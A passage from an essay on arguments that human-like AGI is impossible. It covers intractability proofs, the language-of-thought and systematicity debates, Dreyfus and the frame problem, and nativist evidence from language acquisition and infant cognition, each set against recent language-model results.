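3. Give *M* the paired data as if they were situations and behaviours. Test the program it produces on fresh data, repeat this several times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem in a reasonable time, which is impossible. So there is no such method *M*.

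(Strictly, the result is that AI-by-Learning is "NP-hard". It is intractable on the assumption, which most computer scientists accept, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.)

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys", which look human until someone tests them carefully, and will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

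### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in step 3. AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about human behaviour, so the method *M* only has to work on data about people, but the proof uses *M* on data of any kind. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail on other data, and then there is no contradiction.

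Cryptography provides examples of such data. A short program with a secret key can scramble numbers so thoroughly that the results look random to anyone without the key. Some program could predict the results perfectly, but no practical method will find it from examples. A learning method that failed on this data might still predict human behaviour well, because human behaviour is full of patterns, such as chess moves that follow the rules of the game.

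If *M* has to work on every kind of data, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some things are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that they allow only data that a computer could efficiently generate. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows a vast amount of data that no human would produce.

He also shows that the same proof would imply that tasks machines can already learn are intractable. Its mathematics does not refer to people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection that neural networks learned to classify years ago, or even with sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial to learn. Since machines can learn both tasks, the proof must contain an error.

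For the same reason, the real task could be easier than Ingenia's, even with the generous assumptions. Those assumptions make her task easier in some ways, but having to cope with any data may make it much harder.

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. Candidates include complicated procedures that people can carry out with pencil and paper, such as encryption. But if the training data include the intermediate steps, the procedure may be easy to learn, and if they leave out a secret key, the failure to learn it is of little interest. A repaired proof would also need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to account for learning methods that suit some kinds of data especially well, as certain neural networks suit images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van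 Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

Even a successful repair would have little bearing on superintelligence, because the theorem is about resembling people, not outperforming them. Good's ultraintelligent machine would behave quite unlike any human. A machine that makes errors in many situations can still do reliable work if something else catches them. Claude had no mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate, and the proof checkers would have rejected any invalid step.

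## Thought, language and mental representation

Van Rooij and colleagues accepted that thinking might be computation and doubted only that engineers could find the right program. Other critics hold that computers lack the materials of thought. On their view, a mind works with mental representations, and faster hardware won't give a machine any. Different philosophers have defended different parts of this argument. Put together, it runs:

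1. Thinking consists of operations on mental representations, which have content (they are about something) and structure (they have parts that can recur in other representations).
2. In humans, these representations depend on language.
3. Computers have only symbols that mean nothing to the machine, or statistics about which symbols occur together.
4. More computing power lets a machine handle more symbols faster, but it gives them neither content nor structure.
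5. So more computing power won't produce thought.

Searle claimed that a computer's symbols have no content, and he thought a machine could behave perfectly well without any. The claim that a computer's inner states lack the right structure is easier to test, because a system without that structure should fail at things people find easy.

### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) is the best-known statement of the idea that thinking works on structured representations. Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses the example of someone who believes that whales are mammals. On this view, the person's mind contains a Mentalese sentence, with words for whales and mammals, that guides reasoning and action in the way beliefs do. If the mind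 also contains the sentence that Moby Dick is a whale, a mechanical process can produce the sentence that Moby Dick is a mammal. The meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they are arranged, a property called compositionality.

According to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Fodor took his main reasons for the hypothesis from the linguist Noam Chomsky and applied them to thought. One is productivity. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts with a finite brain, so they must build them from a limited stock of parts. The other is systematicity, which means, for example, that anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. This is easy to explain if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order, but it would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a single state without parts.

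The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that every belief needs a separate representation. He had heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This described the program's play well, but the program contained no explicit statement of it. Fodor replied that a rule can be built into the way a system works without the system representing it, and that the program still represented the positions of the pieces. This is a reasonable answer, though in giving it Fodor concedes that some intelligent behaviour has no corresponding inner sentence.

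Fodor's theory does little to support the rest of the argument. Mentalese isn't English or any other spoken language, and Rey (1998) points out in *Language of thought* that chimpanzees could have it. Fodor also thought computers were the right kind of machine for Mentalese, because they change symbols according to the symbols' structure. If he was right, a computer could think, provided its symbols had the right causal connections with the world.

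### The challenge to neural networks

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks. Suppose a network represents that John loves Mary by switching on three features: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. To add that Bill hates Sally, it switches on three more. But the same six features would be on if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. A designer could add a separate feature for each combination, such as "hater of Mary", but would then need about as many features as there are sentences. The paper cites an estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

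They compared a mind without structured representations to someone who learns a language from a phrase book. Such a person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, while a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn knew that a network could have structured symbols, since engineers can use one to build a Turing machine. They argued that connectionists, who think the mind is a neural network, face a dilemma. If the network's representations have parts that it can recombine, then the network is only the hardware for a symbol system, and the symbol system explains the thinking. If they don't, the network might still happen to be systematic, but one could just as easily build a network that can represent Ann loving Bob but not Bob loving Ann. So being a network doesn't explain why every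 human mind is systematic.

This argument is about how to explain human minds. It allows for some networks being systematic, and an engineer needs only one such network. So even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to think AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the whole dispute between networks and symbol systems as "mathematically nonsensical", because a Turing machine can run both. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted that a network can implement a symbol system. They were asking which description explains thought, and running both on the same machine doesn't settle that, since two programs can work very differently on the same computer.

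The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and others replied that a network can store structure without storing the parts side by side. A toy version needs only two numbers per thought. Let Ann be 2 and Bob be 5. Multiply the one who loves by (1, 1) and the one who is loved by (1, −1), then add:

- Ann loves Bob: 2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (7, −3)
- Bob loves Ann: 5 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (7, 3)

The numbers 7 and −3 together encode the thought that Ann loves Bob. Half their sum is 2, which stands for Ann, the one who loves, and half their difference is 5, which stands for Bob, the one she loves. Neither 7 nor −3 stands for Ann. A network that uses this code for that thought can also use it for the thought that Bob loves Ann.

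Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that if a system can only recover the parts of a representation, those parts can't drive its reasoning as literal parts do. Chalmers disagreed, having trained a small network to turn encoded active sentences into passive ones without first recovering their parts. The philosopher Murat Aydede thinks that codes like Smolensky's are just another physical form a language of thought could take, and this seems right. If so, a network can have the language of thought that Fodor believed a mind needed.

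### Lake and Baroni's experiment

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and a network on an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new instructions, some of which required longer rows of circles than any in the examples. They produced the correct row about 81% of the time. Some of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as replacing every word with a single circle.

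The network was a small transformer, the type of network that large language models use. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of similar puzzles in which the words kept changing their meanings, so it had to work out what "dax" meant from a few examples each time instead of memorising it. After training, it did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes. Of the seven models Lake and Baroni compared, the purely symbolic ones were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, while the other networks were flexible but unsystematic. Devitt, who wrote New York University's account of the work, reported that GPT-4, then among the best language models, did worse than both the people and the trained network.

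In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives the example of a network that has learned the word "twice" and is then given the new verb "to tiktok". It can immediately understand "to tiktok twice".

Lake and Baroni conclude that they have answered the 1988 challenge. Their result answers it for systematicity, but less so for productivity, because the network failed standard tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentences than those in its training. Fodor's followers can also argue that the special training explains the result, not the network's design. This objection matters for a theory of children's minds, since no child receives such training, but engineers can train a machine however they like.

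### Representations inside language models

Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next piece of text, but predicting it well might require more than word statistics. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that any sufficiently powerful system that learns from language acquires a compressed model of the world. People have put many of their concepts and much of their knowledge of causes into words, so a system that learns to use the words can reconstruct the concepts.

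Researchers have found some of these structures. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The network produced a pattern of activity that stood for Texas before it answered "Austin", although the question never mentioned Texas. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a direct association between the words "Dallas" and "Austin", the replacement wouldn't have changed its answer in this way.

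The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same patterns for smallness and for oppositeness in all three languages, and a separate pattern for the language of the answer. The researchers could change each pattern without disturbing the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked parts that can recombine like this, and these parts don't belong to any particular spoken language.

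The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, so nobody knows how much of a model's behavior depends on such patterns. Searle would say that the Texas pattern is about Texas only for the people who label it. But the experiments are hard to reconcile with the claim that a language model contains only statistics about words.

### Thinking without language

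Another claim in the argument is that human thought depends on language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence that the brain handles language and thought separately. Some people with severe brain damage can hardly produce or understand a sentence, yet they can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out cause and effect. Others speak fluently but reason poorly. In brain scans, the areas that respond when people read or listen show little response when the same people do sums or solve logic puzzles. According to MIT News' *What is language for*, scientists could hardly test whether thought depends on language before they had tools like brain scans.

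In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (2024), Watumull replies that language creates thoughts, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. This may describe much of ordinary mental life, but it doesn't explain how someone who has lost language can still play chess.

A better objection is that these patients learned to speak long before their injuries. They may have acquired some concepts, such as exact large numbers, with the help of words they no longer need. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* argues that language may give people abilities they wouldn't otherwise have, and Fedorenko and colleagues' evidence about adults doesn't rule this out. It does count strongly against the claim that adults can think only in words.

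If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, a chatbot's fluency is poor evidence that it can reason, since some people have one ability without the other. For the same reason, a machine that used language very differently from humans might still reason well. Tests of reasoning, such as the mathematics of 2026, are therefore better evidence about a machine's abilities than its conversation is.

### Descartes's test and creative language use

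René Descartes thought that conversation would always expose a machine. In 1637 he wrote that a machine might utter words, even in response to what someone did to it, but could never arrange them in enough ways to reply sensibly to everything said to it, as even the least intelligent people can. His claim has failed as a prediction about behaviour. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

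Chomsky developed Descartes's remark into an account of what he called the creative aspect of language use. Ordinary human speech shows all three properties of this creative aspect at once. Carchidi argues in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025) that language models have none of them in the full sense.

| Property | In people | In language models, according to Carchidi |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from stimuli | Situations prompt remarks but don't cause them | The input and the program determine the output |
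| Unboundedness | People combine words without limit to express new thoughts | Models produce new strings of words, but don't pair them with meanings |
| Appropriateness | Remarks suit the situation and make sense to others | Outputs suit the situation, but only because the input forces them to |

Carchidi's claim about stimuli depends on treating people and machines differently. He rejects the objection that a person's brain state causes each remark, just as a model's input and weights cause its output. He argues that calling a brain state a stimulus would make the term meaningless, and that physical causes explain how words combine but not what they mean. But if inner states don't count as stimuli in people, they shouldn't count in machines. A model that works on a task for hours also produces much of its own input, in notes and intermediate results. Carchidi is right that adding randomness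 wouldn't make a model free, but he gives no independent test for the kind of freedom people are supposed to have.

On unboundedness, he accepts that models can write new text. His evidence that they don't pair words with meanings includes distortions in their output and failures to follow instructions. But people make mistakes too, and no one concludes that their words mean nothing to them. This evidence also weakens as models improve, so it is a risky basis for a claim about the nature of machines.

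Carchidi concedes that the outputs are functionally appropriate, so his argument is more about minds than performance. He doubts that future systems could use language as people do, but he leaves the question open.

In a 2024 essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Philosopher*, the philosopher Alva Noë argues that speakers change their language by constantly asking each other what they mean and objecting to each other's choice of words. He thinks a machine that merely follows the existing rules has only the "shell or semblance" of this. But a language model can query a word or propose a better one, so the difference he has in mind must be that the machine has nothing at stake when it does so.

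### Landgrebe and Smith on conversation

Before their book on complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had argued for the same conclusion from conversation alone:

1. There can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue.
2. So no computer program can implement such a model.
3. An AGI must be able to take part in human dialogue.
4. So there can be no AGI.

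Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine could learn to converse, for three reasons. Dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough examples to learn from. And much of what people mean is implicit, so recordings leave it out. "It's cold in here", for instance, can be a request to shut the window. They considered interviews on YouTube too stylised to be much use as training data, and recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa completely useless.

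In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith could write that nothing close to human dialogue had been achieved. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text to talk about almost anything and to pick up a good deal of what people leave unsaid. A reviewer of Landgrebe and Smith's book wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning. Models do still misunderstand people, and Landgrebe and Smith can insist on a higher standard, human dialogue "in its full generality". But their argument about training data implied that machines would stay far from ordinary conversation, and this has turned out to be wrong.

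Landgrebe and Smith support the claim that AGI requires dialogue by listing what people would use AGI for. A robot that moves goods has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that handles insurance claims has to understand the documents. These examples show that language makes a machine more useful, but not that intelligence requires it. Fedorenko and colleagues' patients are counterexamples to that requirement, because they have lost most of their language and can still solve hard problems.

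In the book, Landgrebe and Smith went further. Rapaport quotes their statement that mastery of language is "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". If it is sufficient, anyone who thinks that current models have mastered language must conclude that AGI already exists, which would undermine their position. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this conclusion by denying that the models have mastered language. Someone impressed by the models' conversation but not by their judgement would do better to deny that mastery of language is sufficient. Rapaport also asks why a machine would need a model that predicts conversations, since people can talk to others without being able to predict what they will say.

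### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI from the opposite direction. He thought that its researchers had far too much faith in representations. He began his critique while teaching at MIT in the early 1960s. A few years earlier, Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that such forecasts rested on four assumptions that nobody had tested:

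- **Biological:** the brain works with something like on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information.
- **Epistemological:** people can state all knowledge in formal terms, whether or not their own minds store it that way.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can stand for.

Dreyfus thought that AI needed at least one of these four assumptions to be true, and that all four were probably false. Neurons, for example, depend on continuous quantities such as timing, as well as the on/off firing that the biological assumption describes. Few researchers still held that assumption by the early 1970s, so the other three matter more.

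Dreyfus's own account of intelligence drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He accepted that people sometimes reason step by step with explicit symbols, usually when a problem is unfamiliar, but held that most of the time they act skilfully without doing so. An experienced driver slows down for a bend without consulting a rule about speed, and a good chess player sees a strong move before working out why it is strong. Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules but stop relying on them as they become experts. In his view, this kind of skill needs no inner description of the situation. It depends on having a body, needs and a culture, which together make some things stand out as important.

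Dreyfus was right that the early forecasts would fail, but he was less reliable about particular tasks. He had remarked that no program could yet play decent chess, and in the late 1960s he lost a game to one called Mac Hack. He protested that he had never said a computer would be unable to play. Deep Blue's later success suggests that a machine can match a human skill without working the way humans do.

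### The frame problem

Dreyfus's best evidence came from a difficulty that AI researchers discovered themselves. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic. If a robot paints a box red, the box's colour changes, but its position and the number of chairs in the room don't. A program that reasons by strict logic can't assume any of this unless someone states it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, it might need up to 100,000 rules, most of them for things that stay the same. This is the frame problem in its original form. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

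Philosophers usually use the term "frame problem" for the broader question of how a system can tell what is relevant without first examining everything that isn't. Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it explodes. The robot had the bomb's position in memory but did not infer that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

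The designers build a second robot that checks the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant. The bomb explodes again while the robot is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences.

Dreyfus thought the approach itself created this problem. Programmers had divided the world into separate facts and then needed rules for putting the right ones back together. But rules about which facts matter need further rules about when they apply. In his view, people don't face the problem because they are already involved in a situation and never have to look for the relevant facts from outside it.

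### Relevance and common sense in learning systems

The obvious reply is that engineers no longer write the facts and rules by hand, because a neural network learns from examples which features of a situation matter. This looks like a concession to Dreyfus, and in 2007 he said of the AI researchers he had opposed, "I figure I won and it's over".

Hubert Dreyfus still doubted that neural networks would learn the right generalisations. Any set of examples fits many of them, and he thought a machine would pick the ones people pick only if it had a body and needs like theirs. He and his brother Stuart told a story, which may be a legend, about a network trained to spot tanks in photographs. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

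Language models have done much better than this would suggest. One test of common sense, the Winograd schema, asks what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar alone doesn't determine the answer. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and colleagues reported that models had been scoring about 90% since 2019. They did not conclude that the models had common sense, because a system can learn to do well on one kind of puzzle without having it.

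In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found a weakness in language models that looks much like the frame problem. They added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic questions. In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell in every model tested, in one case by 65%.

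Those models are now old, and METR's long tasks are a much harder test of the ability to pick out what is relevant. A programmer who spends a day or more on a large program has to find the few lines that matter among many thousands. A model that gave every detail equal weight would almost never finish such a task, but public models now often succeed. So these systems can judge relevance well enough to do long stretches of skilled work. Most of METR's tasks involve software, though, where a mistake usually shows up when the program runs. They are weaker evidence about situations where most of what matters is unwritten.

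Dreyfus argued that a sense of relevance comes from having a body and living a human life, but language models have acquired a good deal of it from text. He could reply that it originally came from the people who wrote the training data. That is probably true, but the models still acquired it without having a body or living a human life.

### Two incompatible diagnoses

Dreyfus and the critics who appeal to representation agree that machines won't think as people do, but their reasons conflict. Those critics say computers fail because they have no real mental representations. Dreyfus said AI failed because it treated intelligence as a matter of representations. If skilled coping needs no representations, a machine's lack of them is no obstacle to most intelligent behaviour. But if all thinking consists of operations on structured representations, the programmers Dreyfus criticised had the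 right general plan and merely carried it out badly.

A critic could try to combine the two views by applying them to different parts of the mind. Dreyfus accepted that people use symbols when they stop to reason, so the critic might say that machines lack representations for reasoning and bodies for everything else. This position is consistent, but each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence now counts against the claim about reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith are in a similar position. They say that Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, but they replace his appeal to Heidegger with mathematics. They also make language the test of general intelligence, though Dreyfus treated it as only part of human skill.

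Fodor and Dreyfus agreed about the frame problem. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that what is relevant to a belief can depend on everything else a person believes, while a computer's operations respond only to the structure of the symbols they process. He concluded that computation explains much less of the mind than his admirers supposed. He was objecting to the kind of machine he knew best, which applies fixed rules to separate sentences. A transformer compares each piece of its input with all the earlier pieces and learns how much weight to give them, so his objection applies to it less directly.

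## Inborn structure in the human mind

A transformer starts out as a mass of random numbers and gets almost all its abilities from training data. Nativists, who think that much of the mind is inborn, say that people don't start out like that. They believe children come into the world with structure that guides what they learn, and some of them conclude that a general learner fed with data will never become a mind like ours. Turned against the singularity, the argument runs:

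1. People have inborn structure that shapes what they learn.
2. Without it, a child's experience would be too thin to produce a human mind.
3. Current AI systems learn from data and lack this structure.
4. So more data won't give them minds like ours.
5. A machine without a mind like ours can't surpass people.
6. So more data and computing power won't bring the singularity.

Nearly all the evidence that nativists offer is for steps 1 and 2.

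### Locke's white paper

John Locke gave the classic statement of the opposite view in 1689. He asked his readers to suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters", and argued that experience supplies all its materials. This is the blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, expresses the issue as a formula:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

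Here *a* stands for inborn algorithms, *r* for inborn formats for representing things, *k* for inborn knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and very little *a*.

Every learner needs some *a*. Suppose a learner sees 2, 4 and 8 and has to guess the next number. Doubling gives 16, but adding 2, then 4, then 6 gives 14. Both rules fit the examples, so something in the learner must favour one of them. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no way of choosing is best for every problem. So language models aren't blank slates either, and step 3 can only mean that they have less inborn structure than people, or the wrong sort.

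Inborn structure might be knowledge, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. It might be a learning bias, which leads a child to favor one conclusion over another from the same evidence. Or it might be a bodily capacity, such as a young ibex's ability to walk soon after birth or, for some philosophers, the capacity to feel and care. Engineers can write knowledge into a machine and design a bias into a learning method. Only the bodily capacities could be impossible in principle for them to build, and only if they require a living body.

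### Which "is" to move

Noam Chomsky's main argument for an inborn learning bias is the poverty of the stimulus. Children hear too little, he argued, to work out the grammar that they all end up with. The standard example is how English speakers turn statements into questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", and a child who hears many such pairs could adopt either of two rules:

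- Word-order rule: move the first "is" to the front.
- Main-clause rule: move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The word-order rule and the main-clause rule give the same result for short sentences. But for "The dog that is barking is hungry", the word-order rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the main-clause rule produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

In 1987 the linguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama asked 30 children aged three to five to put questions of this type to a Jabba the Hutt doll. The children made many mistakes, but never the one the word-order rule would produce. Yet sentences that could teach them the difference are rare. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an earlier count that put such sentences at less than 0.1% of those adults address to children. In their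 own collection of texts, they found 0.22%. Chomsky concluded that children are born with a "universal grammar" that keeps them from ever considering the word-order rule.

A child can still hear many examples of a rare kind of sentence. Ten million words, in sentences of about six words each, make some 1.7 million sentences, and even 0.1% of those is 1,700. Other sentences help indirectly. For example, "It is hungry" suggests that "the dog that is barking" works as a single unit, since "it" can replace the whole phrase.

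Language models provide a test, because nobody builds a grammar into them. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar, including questions like these, and it preferred the correct sentence more than 90% of the time on every type. So a learner can pick up such rules from text without an inborn grammar, though this result doesn't show whether it can do so from as little text as a child gets.

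### A child's words and a model's

Most estimates of how many words children hear by age five fall between 10 and 50 million, and the total reaches about 100 million by early adolescence. Developers train large language models on trillions of words. At the rate children hear words, a child would need about 120,000 years to hear one trillion.

Since 2023, researchers have run the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on a standard grammar test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. They still did worse than people on broader tests of language understanding. One paper the organisers singled out found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than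 children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews several years of this work. The best model scored 81% on the grammar test after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with nearly 90% for an individual person. So most of the learning happens in the first 10 million words.

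Models do much worse on the rules that nativists care about. When Yang and colleagues trained transformers on amounts of text that a child might hear, the models chose the correct question only 52 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More text didn't help within that range, and neither did including the rare sentences that show which rule is right. The models did better on other rules, such as the one that leads English speakers to reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", although nobody tells children not to say it. On rules of this type, accuracy rose from 68% with 10 million words to about 82% with 100 million.

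The comparison is unfair in both directions. Children see and touch things, and the people around them respond to what they say. Sight can't be essential, though, since blind children learn to talk. Models may go through the same text ten times, and much of it is written prose that no toddler hears. In one study reviewed by Bazin and colleagues, a model learned as much grammar from Wikipedia as from transcripts of conversations with children, which suggests that it learns differently from a child.

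Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models neither prove nor refute the poverty of the stimulus. Wilcox et al. (2025) are more encouraging and think the challenge has shown that a model can learn robust rules of language from about as many words as a person encounters, though not yet by a method that children could plausibly use. Step 2 still holds for the rules that were hard for the models to learn. Something about children lets them learn these rules from very little language, but it needn't be an inborn grammar.

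### Impossible languages

If people have an inborn grammar, there should be languages that they can't easily learn. Researchers make candidates by distorting real languages, for example by reversing or shuffling the words of each sentence, or by putting a verb's ending four words late, which turns "She walks to the shop every day" into "She walk to the shop every -s day". No known human language has a rule that counts words like this. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and took this as proof that we can learn nothing about human language from them.

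Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it. The models learned English most easily. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and the computer scientist Jeff Mitchell object that only two of the distorted languages were much harder, while several others were almost as easy as English. In one of the two harder languages, the words came in random order, so there was no word order to learn. In the other, each sentence length had its own scrambled order, so the model had to learn many languages at once.

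The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every distorted version was at least somewhat harder to learn. They add that people may not pass the test either, since volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and as well as the real language. They don't deny inborn biases, but think the success of language models is evidence only against biases that are both absolute and specific to language.

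Work on other languages favours the critics. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models didn't learn all real languages better than all impossible ones, and *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary between the two groups. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) suggests that some distortions are harder to learn because models rely on nearby words to predict the next one, and the hardest distortions scatter words that belong together. The difference between learning real and impossible languages may also shrink as models get larger. According to *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), larger models are less sensitive to a language's structure and can learn impossible languages that preserve meaning.

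Chomsky was wrong about "equal facility", but he seems to be right that language models don't share the human limits on grammar. This makes them doubtful models of how a child learns language. It gives us little reason to expect less of them, though, because a learner that can also master languages no human could is more capable in that respect.

### What infants expect of objects

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has looked for inborn knowledge outside language. In a 1983 experiment, she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-old infants a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants stared longer at the two short rods, even though these looked more like the visible ends they had been watching. This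 suggests that they had taken the ends to be parts of one object and were surprised by the gap. They showed no such preference when the rod behind the block stayed still.

In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke now proposes at least six systems of "core knowledge". They cover objects and their motions, agents and their aims, social beings, approximate number, the geometry of places, and the geometry of shapes. She also doubts that anyone could learn abstract ideas such as object, set and place just by associating sensations.

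However, four-month-olds have had time to learn. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with newborns in 1990, the babies stared longer at the whole rod, suggesting that they had seen the partly hidden rod as two pieces. The ability therefore develops after birth, by learning or by growth. Animals provide stronger evidence for inborn structure. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara imprinted newly hatched chicks on a partly hidden triangle. The chicks then preferred a complete triangle to the visible fragments, though they had hardly seen anything else.

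In a 2017 debate, Marcus listed ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality and a sense of places and paths. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that none of the ten had to be inborn. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict the hidden parts of ordinary videos. It learned to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and it did better than chance even when trained on only a week of video. The result shows that a machine can get some of Spelke's core knowledge from experience, though it doesn't show that infants learn about objects this way.

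### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

The strongest evidence for blank-slate AI once seemed to come from board games. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, "starting *tabula rasa*", and that its successor AlphaZero had done the same in chess and shogi. Marcus's 2018 paper lists what the programmers had put in beforehand:

- the rules of each game and the layout of the board
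- Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring moves and countermoves and keeping statistics on the results
- convolution, a network design that recognises a pattern wherever it appears on the board
- in AlphaGo Zero, a procedure that exploits the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value

DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had none of these except convolution. Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaZero's success showed the value of building in the right structure. He also noted that AlphaZero started with less general knowledge than people are born with and more knowledge specific to one game, such as the size of a Go board.

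He was right about AlphaZero, but DeepMind soon removed some of that built-in structure. Its next system, MuZero, wasn't given the rules. It learned how each game responded to its moves, matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also played Atari games. The rules could therefore be learned, but DeepMind kept tree search because a general method for looking ahead was still worth building in.

### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers

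In Kurzweil's account, the mind gets most of its content from experience. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he proposed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly a hundred neurons each. When someone reads the word "PEAR", one recogniser responds to a vertical line and another to a loop, and together they set off a recogniser for the letter P. Others detect E, A and R, and a recogniser at the next level responds to the whole word. Kurzweil thought that all thinking works like this, and that a computer with the same hierarchy would have a mind.

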